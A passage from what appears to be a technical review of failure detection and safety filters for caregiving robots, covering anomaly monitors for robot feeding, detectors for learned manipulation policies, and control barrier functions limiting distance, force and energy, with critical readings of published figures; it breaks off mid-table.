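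| Adapted flow | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

The predictors that use the whole episode go from poor to perfect in the last quarter, while the ones that use one step at a time hardly improve. This may be because only the whole-episode predictors have information about how long the episode has lasted. If few demonstrations ran for the full 20 seconds, the networks would have been trained on few long recordings, and their predictions would differ from one another on any long episode, dangerous or not. Failing robots may also do something very strange in the last five seconds that is detectable only over a longer stretch.

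Keeping the highest score so far can give long episodes higher scores even when the monitor has no information about time. If each step has a 1% chance of producing a high score by accident, 63% of 100-step episodes and 87% of 200-step episodes will contain at least one.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of episode length directly in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*. A robot policy called OpenVLA-OFT failed in 51 of 500 episodes of simulated tabletop tasks with an extra mug in the way. The policy plans eight movements at a time, and failed episodes lasted 28 of these planning rounds on average, against 13 for successful ones. The number of rounds alone separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.999.

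When Li and colleagues gave four detectors only the first five rounds of every episode, the detectors' AUROCs were between 0.51 and 0.60. The best detector reworded the robot's instruction in several ways and measured how much the planned movements changed. For later rounds, the researchers compared only episodes that were still running at the same point, so that differences in episode length could not affect the results. By about the twelfth round, two of the detectors reached 0.70 to 0.79, but many successful episodes had already ended, so the comparison used fewer cases.

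These figures come from a different policy and different detectors, so they cannot be subtracted from Tytarenko's. Comparing only episodes that are still running would work just as well for feeding and bathing and would need no new simulation. Until someone does this, the results up to 30% of the episode are the most trustworthy part of the study, and the 0.001 for feeding at 100% is weak evidence about early warning.

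### Figures that do not fit together

The autoencoder's bathing result at 100% is hard to reconcile with itself. An FPR@TPR95 of 0.85 means that the monitor catches fewer than 95% of bad episodes at every false positive rate below 0.85. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. With a step-shaped curve, the area can be at most

0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 1 ≈ 0.96

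The reported AUROC is 0.97, and rounding does not explain the gap. A large group of episodes with exactly equal scores could explain it, because the curve would then slope instead of rising in a step, but reconstruction errors are rarely equal. A misprint seems more likely, especially as the false positive rate at 75% is only 0.54.

Another entry looks like a copying error. For arm lifting, the autoencoder's AUROC at 10, 20 and 30% of the episode is 0.82, 0.80 and 0.77, the same values as the one-step predictors' FPR@TPR95 at those points. The peer-reviewed version of the study, *Виявлення небезпечної поведінки в політиках імітації нейромережі для робототехніки для догляду* (Tytarenko, 2024), has the same numbers in both places.

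Neither oddity affects the adapted flow, but they make the autoencoder a doubtful baseline. Anyone who wants to rank the methods for a real robot would have to rerun the comparison.

### Detectors that learn only from successes

Since 2024, researchers have tested similar ideas on real robots and on much larger policies. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) monitored diffusion policies and closely related policies. Like Tytarenko, they trained their monitors without failed episodes, because they argue that failures are too varied to collect in advance.

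Their best score also comes from a flow. It uses only the squared size of z and leaves out the stretching term, which is hard to calculate for camera data. In the toy example, the score would be 0.25 for the ordinary speed and 25 for the unusual one. The monitor reads only the two latest observations, so it can't count steps directly. An alarm sounds when the score exceeds a limit that varies over the episode. The researchers calculate this limit from successful runs of the policy.

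Xu and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on a two-armed robot that folded towels and wiped up spills. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, and guessing would give 50%. These figures use whichever score worked best in each setting, so a developer who had to choose one score in advance should expect lower accuracy.

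The monitor took about 0.04 seconds per step, which was fast enough to run during a task. A competing method took 1.45 seconds because it generated 256 possible plans at each step and measured how much they changed from one step to the next. In simulation, that method typically raised its alarm after a successful episode would have ended.

The most worrying result for caregiving was that the monitor sometimes flagged nearly every run, including successful ones, when its limits had been calculated in a different setting. This happened when the robot had to use a green towel after training with white and grey ones, or fold a towel that started out crumpled beside a spatula. Xu and colleagues improved the results by recalculating the limits from successful runs in the new setting. A feeding monitor may have the same problem with a new care recipient, and collecting successful runs would mean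 feeding that person before the monitor works properly.

### Reading the internal activity of a policy

Vision-language-action models are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", into robot movements. One model can attempt many tasks, so training a separate monitor for each is impractical.

*SAFE* (2025) describes a small network that uses a robot model's internal activity to estimate how likely an attempt is to fail. The network is trained on both successful and failed runs. On simulated tasks it wasn't trained on, its average AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative. Its scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.85 depending on the robot model and the set of tasks. The developers also tested it on a real arm with 13 tasks, using 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each.

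The version that scored 0.78 adds a positive number to a run's total at every step, so if successful and failed runs differ in length, the longer ones tend to get higher totals. A version without this accumulation averaged 0.77, so accumulation is unlikely to explain most of the result.

In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) tried to build a monitor that reports what went wrong when it raises an alarm. They break the model's internal activity into thousands of features, of which only a few are active at once, and match some of them to facts such as "the gripper is near the bowl". They keep a match only if the fact is true at least 90% of the time when the feature is active in new episodes. The monitor tracks how long each matched feature stays active and how often it switches on and off. If the feature for closing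 the gripper comes on while the feature for being near the bowl stays off, the monitor can report that the robot decided to close its gripper too early.

With one model in simulation, the monitor reached an AUROC of 0.991. It caught 99% of failures, typically 10 steps after they began, and raised false alarms on 3% of successes. To check that the monitor was not simply timing the attempt, Ahmed and colleagues compared it with a rule that raised an alarm once an attempt had lasted longer than 95% of successful ones. The rule reacted 49 to 158 steps after the failure began, compared with 10 to 28 for the monitor.

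The results were much weaker on a real robot. AUROC was 0.70 when the robot placed a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, and 0.60 when it stacked cups. The best variant reached 0.84 and 0.70 on the same tasks. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the drop to early stopping, because the person supervising the robot ended each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong. Only 9 to 14% of the recorded frames therefore showed the failure, compared with about 65% for one of the simulated models.

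In care, too, someone would stop the robot early, because nobody would let it press a spoon into a person's cheek until a 20-second limit ran out. A monitor may therefore have ten seconds or more of obvious trouble to detect in a simulated failure but only two in a real one. In the stove tests, the best variant still caught 8 of the 11 failures, typically two seconds before the supervisor stopped the arm, and raised one false alarm.

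An explanation of a failure could matter more in care than in a kitchen, because the right response to a spasm depends on whether the spoon is already in the mouth. The explanations are not yet reliable enough to base a response on. For one simulated model, they were right about the type of failure in 15 of 48 cases.

### Early and late alarms

Many evaluations count an alarm at any point in a failed episode as a success. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) also reports a stricter measure, which counts an alarm only if it comes no later than the failure. It includes only alarm thresholds with a false positive rate of at most 40%, so a monitor cannot score well by raising early alarms that interrupt most successful attempts.

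The difference can be large. In one of the simulated test sets, robots that got stuck did so after 10.3 seconds on average, and the time limit was 25.9 seconds. An alarm at 25 seconds would count as a detection under the lenient rule, despite coming almost 15 seconds late. A real robot failed sooner, getting stuck after an average of 3.8 seconds and displacing an object after 4.9.

This measure requires the moment of failure to be marked in each episode. In a simulated caregiving task, software could mark it as the first step at which the force on the person exceeds a limit.

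Even when a monitor detects a failure in time, the robot still needs a useful response. *TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) corrects the policy's movement rather than only raising an alarm. In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed safety research on robots that handle objects over many steps. They say that methods for intervening when a policy is uncertain are immature, and they found little formal proof of safety for tasks that depend on contact. For instance, the alarm limits of Xu and colleagues offer a statistical guarantee about false alarms on successful runs, but not about how many failures they catch.

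### Tests on objects, not people

None of these detectors for general-purpose policies was tested on a robot touching a person. The robots handled objects such as towels, bowls, pots and cups. A person took part in one of Xu and colleagues' tests, but only to pull away the towel the robot was folding. Park and colleagues' detectors, which are older, monitored a robot that fed people, but that robot did not use a general-purpose policy.

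The closest medical example is *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026). Its evaluation used 320 failed and 80 successful runs, some simulated and some from a real robot, and three annotators marked the start of most of the failures. The researchers set each alarm threshold at the highest score from 19 successful runs. If a new successful run is like those 19, it has a one-in-20 chance of scoring higher than all of them, so the expected false alarm rate is 5%. The researchers measured accuracy on recordings, so an alarm could not change what the robot did next.

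Monitors built for handling objects may also lack the most important information for care, which is contact force. The models in *SAFE* receive camera images, an instruction and the state of the robot, but no separate reading of contact force, so a monitor based on their internal activity may miss a spoon pressing harder on a gum. Tytarenko's simulated policies do receive the force at the tool, and in this respect they are closer to what a caregiving robot needs. Xu and colleagues suggest adding sound or touch so that their alarms come earlier.

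## Monitors tested on recordings of real robots

Much of the evidence on monitoring a real feeding robot comes from Daehyung Park, Charles Kemp and their colleagues at Georgia Tech, who published a series of PR2 studies between 2016 and 2019. Their monitors are older than the detectors for learned policies, and their task was easier in one respect, because the PR2 followed preset movements, adjusted to the position of the mouth, so one bite looked much like the next. The researchers could also train each monitor on the same movements it would later be used on, which avoids Tytarenko's policy-stopping problem. Unlike the simulated episodes, though, their recordings involve noisy sensors, real yogurt and a person who can flinch.

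### Following the progress of a bite

In *Multimodal Execution Monitoring for Anomaly Detection During Robot Manipulation*, Park, Erickson and colleagues (2016) monitored four signals during each bite: the force on the spoon, the sound level, the distance from the spoon to the mouth, and the angle between the spoon and the direction into the mouth. A camera located the head from a printed marker attached to it.

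Their monitor uses a hidden Markov model, which describes a process as a series of stages that nobody observes directly. Each stage has its own typical signals and a probability of leading to the next. In a bite, one stage might be the spoon's approach, when there is almost no force and the distance to the mouth shrinks. Another might be when the lips close on the spoon and the force rises and falls. Training finds the stages from recordings of successful bites, so they may not match steps a person would name. The model can only stay in its current stage or move forward.

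The model also learns how the signals vary together in each stage. A force of 2 N might be normal once the spoon is in the mouth but suspicious while the spoon is still 10 cm away. A monitor that uses both force and distance can therefore catch a light knock that a force limit alone would miss.

During a bite, the monitor repeatedly calculates log P(X | λ), the log-likelihood, where X is all the signals so far and λ is the trained model. It raises an alarm if

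log P(X | λ) < μ − cσ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-likelihood of successful bites at the same point in the task. A larger constant c makes the monitor less sensitive.

The monitor identifies "the same point in the task" from the signals so far rather than from elapsed time. The model uses those signals to estimate how probable each stage is. The monitor then finds the most similar estimate among a set of typical moments from successful bites, and uses the μ and σ of that moment. If it relied on elapsed time and the person finished a sentence before opening their mouth, it would compare a waiting spoon with recordings of a spoon already between the lips.

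### Why a fixed threshold fails

The log-likelihood of a normal bite changes a lot as the signals accumulate. The numbers in this table are made up, with c set to 2. They can be positive because they are logarithms of probability densities, which can exceed 1.

| Point in the bite | Normal average μ | Standard deviation σ | Threshold μ − 2σ | A bite in which the spoon hits the cheek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
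| Start | 20 | 5 | 10 | 19 |
| Halfway | 80 | 10 | 60 | 45 |
| End | 140 | 20 | 100 | 90 |

A fixed threshold has to be about 10, or normal bites will set off the alarm as soon as they begin. The bad bite never drops below 19, so it doesn't set off the alarm. A fixed threshold of 60 would catch it but would also stop nearly every normal bite at the start. The moving threshold lets normal bites begin and still catches the bad one halfway through, when its value is 45 and the threshold is 60.

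To test this, the researchers recorded 20 successful and 12 anomalous bites with each of six people without disabilities. To produce the anomalies, they either shifted the robot's estimate of the mouth position by 3 to 8 cm and its angle by up to 15°, or asked the participants to push the spoon or the arm, yell "stop", or make a movement that prevented feeding, such as turning the head. At any false positive rate, the moving threshold caught more of these anomalies than a fixed threshold did. It also did better than a rule based on sudden drops in the log-likelihood.

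Combining all four signals worked better than using any one alone. Force alone did fairly well when the PR2 pushed doors and switches but poorly when it fed people, possibly because the force on a spoon fluctuates while the spoon is in someone's mouth. A force threshold can still limit how hard a feeding robot presses, but it seems a poor way to detect that a bite has gone wrong.

The 2016 monitor was trained and tested on the same person's bites, so each new user would first have had to supply a set of successful bites. Another version from that year, in *Towards Assistive Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator*, passed the model's output to a second program, a support vector machine, which learned to separate normal examples from anomalous ones. This version outperformed the earlier thresholds on recordings from five people. However, the researchers had first removed by hand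 14 outliers that interfered with training. A monitor in daily use would have to handle such recordings, so the results are probably somewhat optimistic.

### A comparison of eight detectors

Park, Kim and Kemp (2019), in *Multimodal anomaly detection for assistive robots*, compared eight detectors on four tasks: closing microwave doors, latching a toolbox, scooping yogurt and feeding it to people. Eight people without disabilities took part in the feeding task, all students or graduates aged 19 to 35.

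The HMM-GP detector had the highest AUROC overall. It combines a hidden Markov model with Gaussian process regression, which fits a smooth curve to data and estimates how uncertain the curve is at each point. It uses the regression to predict the normal log-likelihood from the estimated stage of the task. The 2016 monitor instead chose the closest of a limited number of typical moments, so its threshold moved in jumps.

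The ranking changed when the researchers used synthetic anomalies. HMM-D, an improved version of the 2016 monitor, raised the alarm sooner than HMM-GP and was better at detecting large anomalies. An earlier alarm may matter more than a higher AUROC when a spoon is heading towards someone's eye.

Larger synthetic anomalies also tended to be quicker to detect. This is reassuring for hard collisions but less so for a spoon that presses lightly on a sore gum for several seconds. Using several kinds of signal improved the results, and particular signals made some anomalies easier to detect.

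In *Multimodal Execution Monitoring for Robot-Assisted Feeding*, Park and Kemp report an AUROC of 0.812 for feeding alone, over 352 executions with eight people without disabilities. Recordings of these executions became the test set for the next monitor.

The published counts for this test set may be swapped. The next study reports 160 anomalous and 192 normal executions, but its results for one participant include 24 anomalous and 20 normal. If all eight participants had the same split, the totals would be 192 anomalous and 160 normal. AUROC does not depend on the proportion of anomalies, so a swap would not affect the main results.

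### Fusing 17 signals

Choosing four useful signals by hand requires expertise and may discard information. In 2017, Park and colleagues built a monitor that reads 17 numbers directly from the sensors, 20 times a second: one for sound, three for the force on the spoon, seven for the torques in the arm's joints, and three each for the positions of the spoon and the mouth.

The monitor is a variational autoencoder, so it scores a recording by how badly it reconstructs it. Its encoder and decoder are long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, which carry information forward from earlier moments. At each time step, the encoder compresses the 17 signals into a code of three numbers. The decoder then turns this code into an expected value μᵢ and a spread σᵢ for each signal xᵢ. The anomaly score is

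−log p(x) = ½ Σᵢ [ (xᵢ − μᵢ)²/σᵢ² + log σᵢ² + log 2π ]

The first term makes a deviation count more if the signal is normally steady. Suppose the signals are scaled from 0 to 1 and the force is 0.2 higher than predicted. If the spoon is in the mouth and the decoder predicts a spread of 0.2, this deviation adds 0.5 to the score. If the spoon is still approaching and the predicted spread is 0.02, the same deviation adds 50.

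To adapt the network to this task, the researchers add random noise to the signals and train the network to reconstruct the clean version, which stops it from copying its input. They also train the network to shift its code steadily from one value to another during the bite, so that the code reflects how far the bite has progressed.

The code then helps to set the alarm threshold. A separate program learns from normal bites what score to expect for each code, and the alarm sounds when the actual score exceeds the expected one by a constant margin c. The threshold changes during the bite, as it did in the older hidden Markov model, but that model also widened the margin at points where normal bites varied more.

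### What the AUROC of 0.871 means

The study used 1,555 feeding executions but calculated the AUROC from only the 352 in the earlier test set. The researchers first trained the networks on the other 1,203, which were all normal, and then on the main data. Those 1,203 covered several foods and utensils, and 428 came from one experimenter. For each test, the researchers trained the detector on seven of the eight people in the main data and tested it on the eighth. This is harder and more realistic than the 2016 test because the training data included no recordings of the eighth person.

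The table gives the AUROC of each detector. The four hand-made features are sound, the torque in the first joint, the accumulated force, and the distance from spoon to mouth.

| Detector | Four hand-made features | 17 raw signals |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.512 | 0.505 |
| One-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around normal data | 0.743 | 0.738 |
| HMM-GP | 0.812 | training failed |
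| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.801 |
| LSTM autoencoder | 0.800 | 0.808 |
| LSTM variational autoencoder | 0.856 | 0.871 |

The new detector had the highest score with both kinds of input, although one of its five competitors was random guessing. Most of its advantage came from the detector rather than the input, since moving from four features to 17 signals raised its AUROC by only 0.015 and slightly lowered the ordinary autoencoder's. The new detector beat the next best one by 0.064 on the 17 signals, a gap that the paper's introduction mistakenly gives as the gain from using those signals. Even the gain of 0.015 may partly reflect the additional 1,203 executions, which the 2017 version mentions only for the 17-signal test. The practical benefit of the raw signals is that engineers no longer have to design features by hand.

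In the version published in 2018, Park and colleagues also tested the parts of the monitor separately. At the same false positive rate, the monitor caught more anomalies with the moving threshold than with a fixed one. Replacing the variational autoencoder with an ordinary LSTM autoencoder made the results worse with either threshold.

If the scores of normal and anomalous bites follow two bell curves of equal width, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.871 would have to interrupt about 52% of normal bites to catch 95% of the anomalies. If it interrupted only 5% of normal bites, it would catch slightly less than half of the anomalies. The real scores may not follow bell curves, but a monitor with this AUROC is unlikely to catch nearly all anomalies while rarely interrupting normal bites.

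### Twelve staged anomalies

The researchers chose 12 types of anomaly using fault tree analysis, which traces an accident back to its possible causes. Each type is caused by the user, the surroundings or the robot.

Five of the types involve unexpected contact:

- the user touches the robot
- the user eats aggressively
- the user collides with the utensil
- something in the surroundings collides with the robot
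- a robot fault makes the utensil collide with the user

The other seven do not necessarily involve contact:

- the user makes a sound
- there is a noise in the room
- something hides the user's face from the camera
- the user misses the utensil
- a robot fault makes the utensil miss the mouth
- the mouth is out of reach
- the robot freezes

Participants watched videos of the anomalies they had to produce, then chose the timing and strength themselves. Normal and anomalous bites came in random order. Participants also had to keep their upper bodies still and take the food with their lips, to imitate one kind of limited mobility.

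The paper gives one AUROC for all 12 types together, so readers can't tell which ones the monitor missed. This is a serious limitation for safety, because a noise in the room and a spoon in the cheek count equally. If all 12 types were equally common and the monitor perfectly distinguished the seven types without contact from normal bites, its AUROC for the five contact types could be as low as 0.69 and the overall figure would still be 7/12 × 1 + 5/12 × 0.69 ≈ 0.87. The monitor may instead detect collisions well and missed bites poorly.

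The published version shows one large and one small collision between the spoon and a participant's face. Both times, the score rose as the force built up, and the monitor raised an alarm. These examples show that the monitor can detect light contact, but not how reliably it does so.

Staging also affects how hard the collisions are. A person who deliberately moves their face into a flexible silicone spoon can control the force and stop before it hurts. A spasm could produce a harder blow, which might be easier to detect but leave less time to respond. A robot that slowly pushes its spoon into the gum of someone who cannot pull away would produce a different pattern, which none of the 12 types clearly represents.

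### Identifying the type and cause

An alarm is more useful if the robot can also identify the cause of the problem. A collision may happen because the user leaned forward or because the robot estimated the mouth's position incorrectly. Moving back and trying again may be reasonable in the first case, but in the second the robot should probably locate the mouth again before it moves.

In *A multimodal execution monitor with anomaly classification for robot-assisted feeding*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2017) added a neural network that classifies each detected anomaly by type and cause. It combines features from hidden Markov models, which capture how the signals change over time, with features from a convolutional network, a kind often used for images. The researchers tested the system with eight people without disabilities and then at the home of Henry Evans, who has been quadriplegic and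 unable to speak since a stroke.

| | Eight people in the laboratory | Henry Evans at home |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting anomalies | 83% | 86% |
| Identifying the type | 90% | 90% |
| Identifying the cause | 81% | 54% |

Detection and classification by type remained accurate in the home, but accuracy in identifying the cause fell by 27 percentage points. The home test involved a different PR2, changing light and a user with a severe disability, any of which could have contributed to the drop. The classifier that Jenamani, Stabile and colleagues later built to recognise kinds of contact also became less accurate in less controlled conditions, so laboratory results may be a poor guide to performance elsewhere.

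The figures for type and cause cover only anomalies that the monitor detected. If detection accuracy is roughly the share of anomalies that raise an alarm, the system both detected the anomaly and identified its cause in about 67% of cases in the laboratory (0.83 × 0.81) and 46% at home (0.86 × 0.54). A robot that chose its response from the cause alone would then respond correctly to fewer than half of the anomalies at home.

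The detection accuracy for the home is also hard to interpret, because Park and Kemp report 86.36% of 110 executions, or 95 correct decisions, without saying how many executions were anomalous. If 95 had been normal, a monitor that never raised an alarm would have achieved the same accuracy. Reporting true and false positive rates would have avoided this problem.

In the complete feeding system that Park and colleagues described in 2019, an alarm makes the robot stop and move its arm back to where the current subtask began, keeping the spoon level to avoid spills. This response is sensible if the spoon is approaching the mouth, but not if it is in the mouth of someone having a spasm. Classifying the type of anomaly could help prevent this, but only if the designers also programmed a different response for that case.

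### From recordings to everyday meals

The recordings include difficulties that simulated episodes leave out. The spoon touches real lips and teeth, the camera sometimes loses sight of the face, and people take different amounts of time to eat. The results are therefore good evidence that a monitor can follow a real bite from ordinary sensor readings and recognise many staged disturbances.

These recordings are weaker evidence about how often the monitor would interrupt a normal meal. The closest thing to a long trial came from the system's first author, who does not have a disability and fed himself with the PR2 on 22 days in 2017. Of 444 executions, 16 failed, some because of false alarms and others because of a camera fault, collisions, a system freeze or unknown reasons. Even if all 16 had been false alarms, the false-alarm rate would have been only 3.6%.

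That rate is low enough for daily use, but it came from an experienced user who knew how the robot moved. It also doesn't show how many dangerous bites the monitor would have caught at the same setting. Under the bell-curve assumption above, even the LSTM variational autoencoder would catch only about 42% of the staged anomalies if it interrupted 3.6% of normal bites.

In the later study with eight people with motor impairments, the robot succeeded in 99 of 100 feeding attempts, and the one failure happened because a participant accidentally pressed the stop button. The researchers had made the detector less sensitive for this study, so the result can't show how often a properly sensitive monitor would interrupt such users.

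The labels in such recordings can also miss harm. In the PR2 system, users could mark each execution as a success or a failure, and the researchers used these answers to train and test the monitor. Someone who got their yogurt might click "success" even if the spoon had scraped their gum, and the monitor would then learn that the scrape was normal. Asking separately whether the bite hurt would help, except for users who cannot feel the contact.

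Some of the signals are less useful for the people who most need care. A microphone can detect a person crying out, which participants in the 2016 study tested by yelling "stop". Evans could not have raised an alarm this way. For a user who cannot speak, the microphone mainly picks up room noise, so it may add false alarms without offering the same protection.

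## Robot experiments with filters that correct unsafe movements

A safety filter checks each movement that the policy proposes and replaces any that would lead to an unsafe state. An alarm only signals that something looks wrong, so someone still has to program what the robot does next.

A filter has to intervene before a collision becomes unavoidable. Suppose a spoon is 3 cm from a person's cheek and moving towards it at 50 cm/s, and the arm can slow down by at most 2 m/s². The spoon needs about 6 cm to stop, so it will hit the cheek whatever the robot does. To prevent the collision, the arm had to start braking about 3 cm earlier. The filter therefore has to keep the robot in states from which it can still avoid harm, which exclude some states where no harm has happened yet.

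### The barrier condition

Engineers often describe the safe states with a control barrier function, h(x), which assigns a number to each state x of the robot and its surroundings. The number is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The filter allows only movements that satisfy

ḣ ≥ −c · h

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes and c is a positive constant. Far from the limit, h is large and can fall quickly, but at the limit h is 0 and must not fall.

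The proof that this works uses the product h·e^(ct), where t is time. The product changes at the rate (ḣ + c·h)e^(ct), which the condition keeps at zero or above, so the product never falls. Therefore h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−ct), and a robot that starts in a safe state stays in one.

For a rule that keeps the tool at least 10 cm from the person, h = d − 10, where d is the distance in centimetres. If the tool approaches at speed v and the person keeps still, ḣ = −v, so the condition becomes v ≤ c(d − 10). The table uses c = 2 per second.

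| Distance | h | Fastest approach allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 20 | 40 cm/s |
| 15 cm | 5 | 10 cm/s |
| 11 cm | 1 | 2 cm/s |
| 10 cm | 0 | 0 |
| 8 cm | −2 | must retreat at 4 cm/s or faster |

The filter then chooses the permitted movement closest to the planned one. If the planned movement is 30 cm/s towards the person and 10 cm/s sideways from a distance of 15 cm, the filter reduces the approach speed to 10 cm/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged, whereas an alarm would have stopped both movements.

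The proof holds only if the robot and the person behave as the equations assume. If the person's head moves towards the tool at 20 cm/s, the distance shrinks at the robot's approach speed plus 20 cm/s, and at 15 cm the robot has to retreat at 10 cm/s. A filter whose equations leave out the person's movement would still allow the robot to advance at 10 cm/s.

### Why contact needs a limit on force

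A minimum-distance rule prevents a robot from completing a task that requires contact. With the 10 cm limit, the spoon slows as it nears the limit and never reaches the mouth. With a limit of zero, a spoon that starts 30 cm away gets within a millimetre of the lips after three seconds but never touches them.

A designer could set the limit to −2 mm, which would let the tool press 2 mm into the skin. But the force at that depth depends on the tissue. If the tissue acts like a spring, the force is F = k·p, where p is the depth and k is the stiffness. With illustrative stiffness values of 1 N/mm for soft flesh and 10 N/mm for a thin layer of tissue over bone, pressing 2 mm deep produces 2 N on the flesh and 20 N over the bone.

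The barrier condition can limit force directly. Assistive robotics commonly uses a 10 N limit, which is probably a round number rather than a measured threshold. For this limit, h = 10 − F, where F is the contact force in newtons. Pressing inwards at speed v raises the force at the rate k·v, where k is the contact stiffness, so the condition becomes v ≤ c(10 − F)/k, with c again 2 per second.

| Force now | Fastest pressing allowed, 1 N/mm | Fastest pressing allowed, 10 N/mm |
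|---|---|---|
| 0 N | 20 mm/s | 2 mm/s |
| 5 N | 10 mm/s | 1 mm/s |
| 9 N | 2 mm/s | 0.2 mm/s |
| 12 N | must withdraw at 4 mm/s | must withdraw at 0.4 mm/s |

This rule permits contact, but it depends on the stiffness estimate. Suppose the filter uses a stiffness of 1 N/mm, but the spoon is resting on a gum with a stiffness of 10 N/mm, and the robot chooses a new movement every 0.1 seconds, as in Assistive Gym. The filter allows 20 mm/s, so the spoon advances 2 mm before the next check and the force reaches 20 N, twice the limit. The filter then moves the spoon back at 20 mm/s, which brings the force back to zero. The spoon would tap the gum this way five times a second. Checking more often or assuming the stiffest tissue that the tool could touch would prevent this.

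The force rule also does not limit how fast the spoon approaches, because the force is zero until contact. A spoon that arrives at 20 cm/s reaches 10 N on the stiff tissue after pressing in 1 mm, which takes 5 milliseconds. A feeding robot therefore needs a speed limit before contact as well as a force limit during it.

### Household rules in E2-CARE

*Embodiment Meets Environment* describes E2-CARE, a system that uses barrier conditions to adapt a caregiving robot's movements to its surroundings. The system builds a scene graph, a three-dimensional map that links people, objects and parts of the robot by relations such as contact or containment. A planner divides the task into skills, such as picking up a utensil, and the system adds constraints to each skill.

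The developers fix the hard constraints in advance. In their example of cutting with a knife, the robot must stay within its joint limits, keep its parts at least 5 cm from one another and stay at least 10 cm away from people. A language model proposes the soft constraints based on the task, the user's preferences and the relevant part of the scene graph. For someone who watches television while eating, it might propose keeping the arm out of their line of sight and moving it slowly.

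At each moment, the filter chooses the joint velocities u that minimise

‖u − u_cmd‖² + Σ sᵢ²

Here u_cmd is the planned set of velocities and sᵢ is the amount by which the filter relaxes soft constraint i. The filter can't relax hard constraints. Another limit caps the difference between u and u_cmd. If someone lunges at the robot and satisfying a hard constraint would require a larger correction than this limit allows, the problem has no solution, so the developers need another way to handle that case.

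The published equation for ḣ includes the robot's movement but not the person's, so the proof does not guarantee the distance between them while the person is moving. The system does track people with a camera, and the robot backs away when someone gets too close. The researchers acknowledge that safety also depends on accurate perception.

A test of whether the system could identify suitable constraints compared its output with labels from three people. Given a perfect scene graph, the system found between 89% and 95% of the constraints the people listed, depending on the task.

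They then ran the whole system in 130 simulated homes, 30 of which had equipment such as hospital beds and hoists. The table gives the share of time steps in which one of the robots, a Kinova Gen3 arm, satisfied every constraint.

| Scenario | E2-CARE | With perfect perception | Without constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding in front of the television | 96% | 100% | 35% |
| Feeding at a shared meal | 90% | 95% | 36% |
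| Cooking near the care recipient | 92% | 100% | 46% |
| Cooking with a caregiver present | 83% | 89% | 31% |
| Bathing on a bathtub chair | 75% | 83% | 34% |
| Bathing in bed | 66% | 74% | 42% |
| Combing hair in front of the television | 87% | 97% | 38% |
| Combing hair during a conversation | 85% | 96% | 33% |

The paper's text gives a range of 82.8% to 96.1%, which excludes both bathing scenarios. In bed bathing, the robot broke at least one constraint in about a third of the time steps. The figures combine hard and soft constraints, so a violation could range from blocking the television to coming too close to the person. Perfect perception would have added only about eight percentage points, so most of the shortfall has another cause. The arm may have too little room to satisfy every constraint around a bed.

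None of the constraints measures force. The paper lists distance, region, orientation and velocity as the quantities a constraint can use, and its examples also include joint limits. A simulated bath could therefore satisfy every constraint while the washcloth pressed too hard.

The studies with real people covered feeding and meal preparation, with five participants aged 20 to 26 in each. At a shared meal, participants rated E2-CARE significantly higher for safety, appropriate behaviour and satisfaction than the same robot without constraints. In the cooking scenario, the robot turned its knife away and kept its distance when a person approached. For safety reasons, the researchers did not test the unconstrained version with a knife, so the cooking ratings cannot be compared with a version without constraints. All the ratings are participants' opinions, and the paper reports no contact forces.

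During bite transfer, E2-CARE relies on its compliant controller, force thresholds and emergency stop to avoid pressing too hard. The feeding study is therefore evidence that the filter can control the robot's movement around people, but it does not test a barrier condition on the force the robot applies in someone's mouth.

The filter's calculation takes about 0.15 milliseconds, fast enough to run between motor commands. Building the scene graph and proposing constraints together take about five seconds, so the system does this only once per skill. If the person turns on the television halfway through a bite, the robot may have no constraint against blocking the screen until the next skill begins.

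### Limiting the energy of a touch

A robot that picks a small object out of someone's palm can hardly avoid touching the hand. In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a policy for this task, with a simulated hand modelled as a flat plate. They set the contact force limit at 50 N.

The reward gives 500 points for reaching the object and, on contact, adds 2 × (50 − F), where F is the force in newtons. The paper has separate formulas for forces above and below the 50 N limit, but both simplify to 50 − F. Each extra newton therefore removes two points whether the force is above or below the limit, so training favours gentle contact, but the reward does not make 50 N a firm boundary. Ignoring the smaller terms for smooth movement and speed, a touch at 100 N still earns 400 points, and the total falls to zero at 300 N.

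In simulation, the policy exceeded 50 N of force in 52% of runs when the reward covered only reaching the hand. Adding the force term cut this to 13%, and the full reward cut it to 0.2%, although elsewhere the paper reports one violation in 1,000 episodes, which would be 0.1%. The policy completed about 87% of episodes. SAC-Lagrangian, an existing method that trains with constraints, had the same violation rate but completed only 56%.

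The 0.2% figure does not apply to a 10 N limit. The simulated forces averaged 9.9 N with a standard deviation of 14.7 N, so some contacts must have been well above 10 N.

Before using the policy on people, Mulkana and colleagues added a filter that limits the gripper's kinetic energy, the energy it has because it is moving:

h = E_max − ½mv²

The experiments used a kinetic energy limit, E_max, of 0.30 joules, roughly the energy of a small apple dropped from 30 cm. With a moving mass m of 0.93 kg, the filter limits speed to √(2 × 0.30/0.93), or about 0.8 metres per second. If the policy commands a higher speed, the filter slows the movement without changing its direction.

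The paper goes too far in presenting this as a guarantee that the force stays below 50 N, whatever the properties of the hand. If a body part can't move away and acts as a spring of stiffness k, it stops the gripper when its compression p satisfies ½mv² = ½kp². The peak force is therefore √(2Ek), where E is the gripper's kinetic energy, so it increases with the stiffness of the body part.

| Stiffness of the tissue | Peak force at 0.30 J | Energy limit for 10 N | Speed limit for 10 N |
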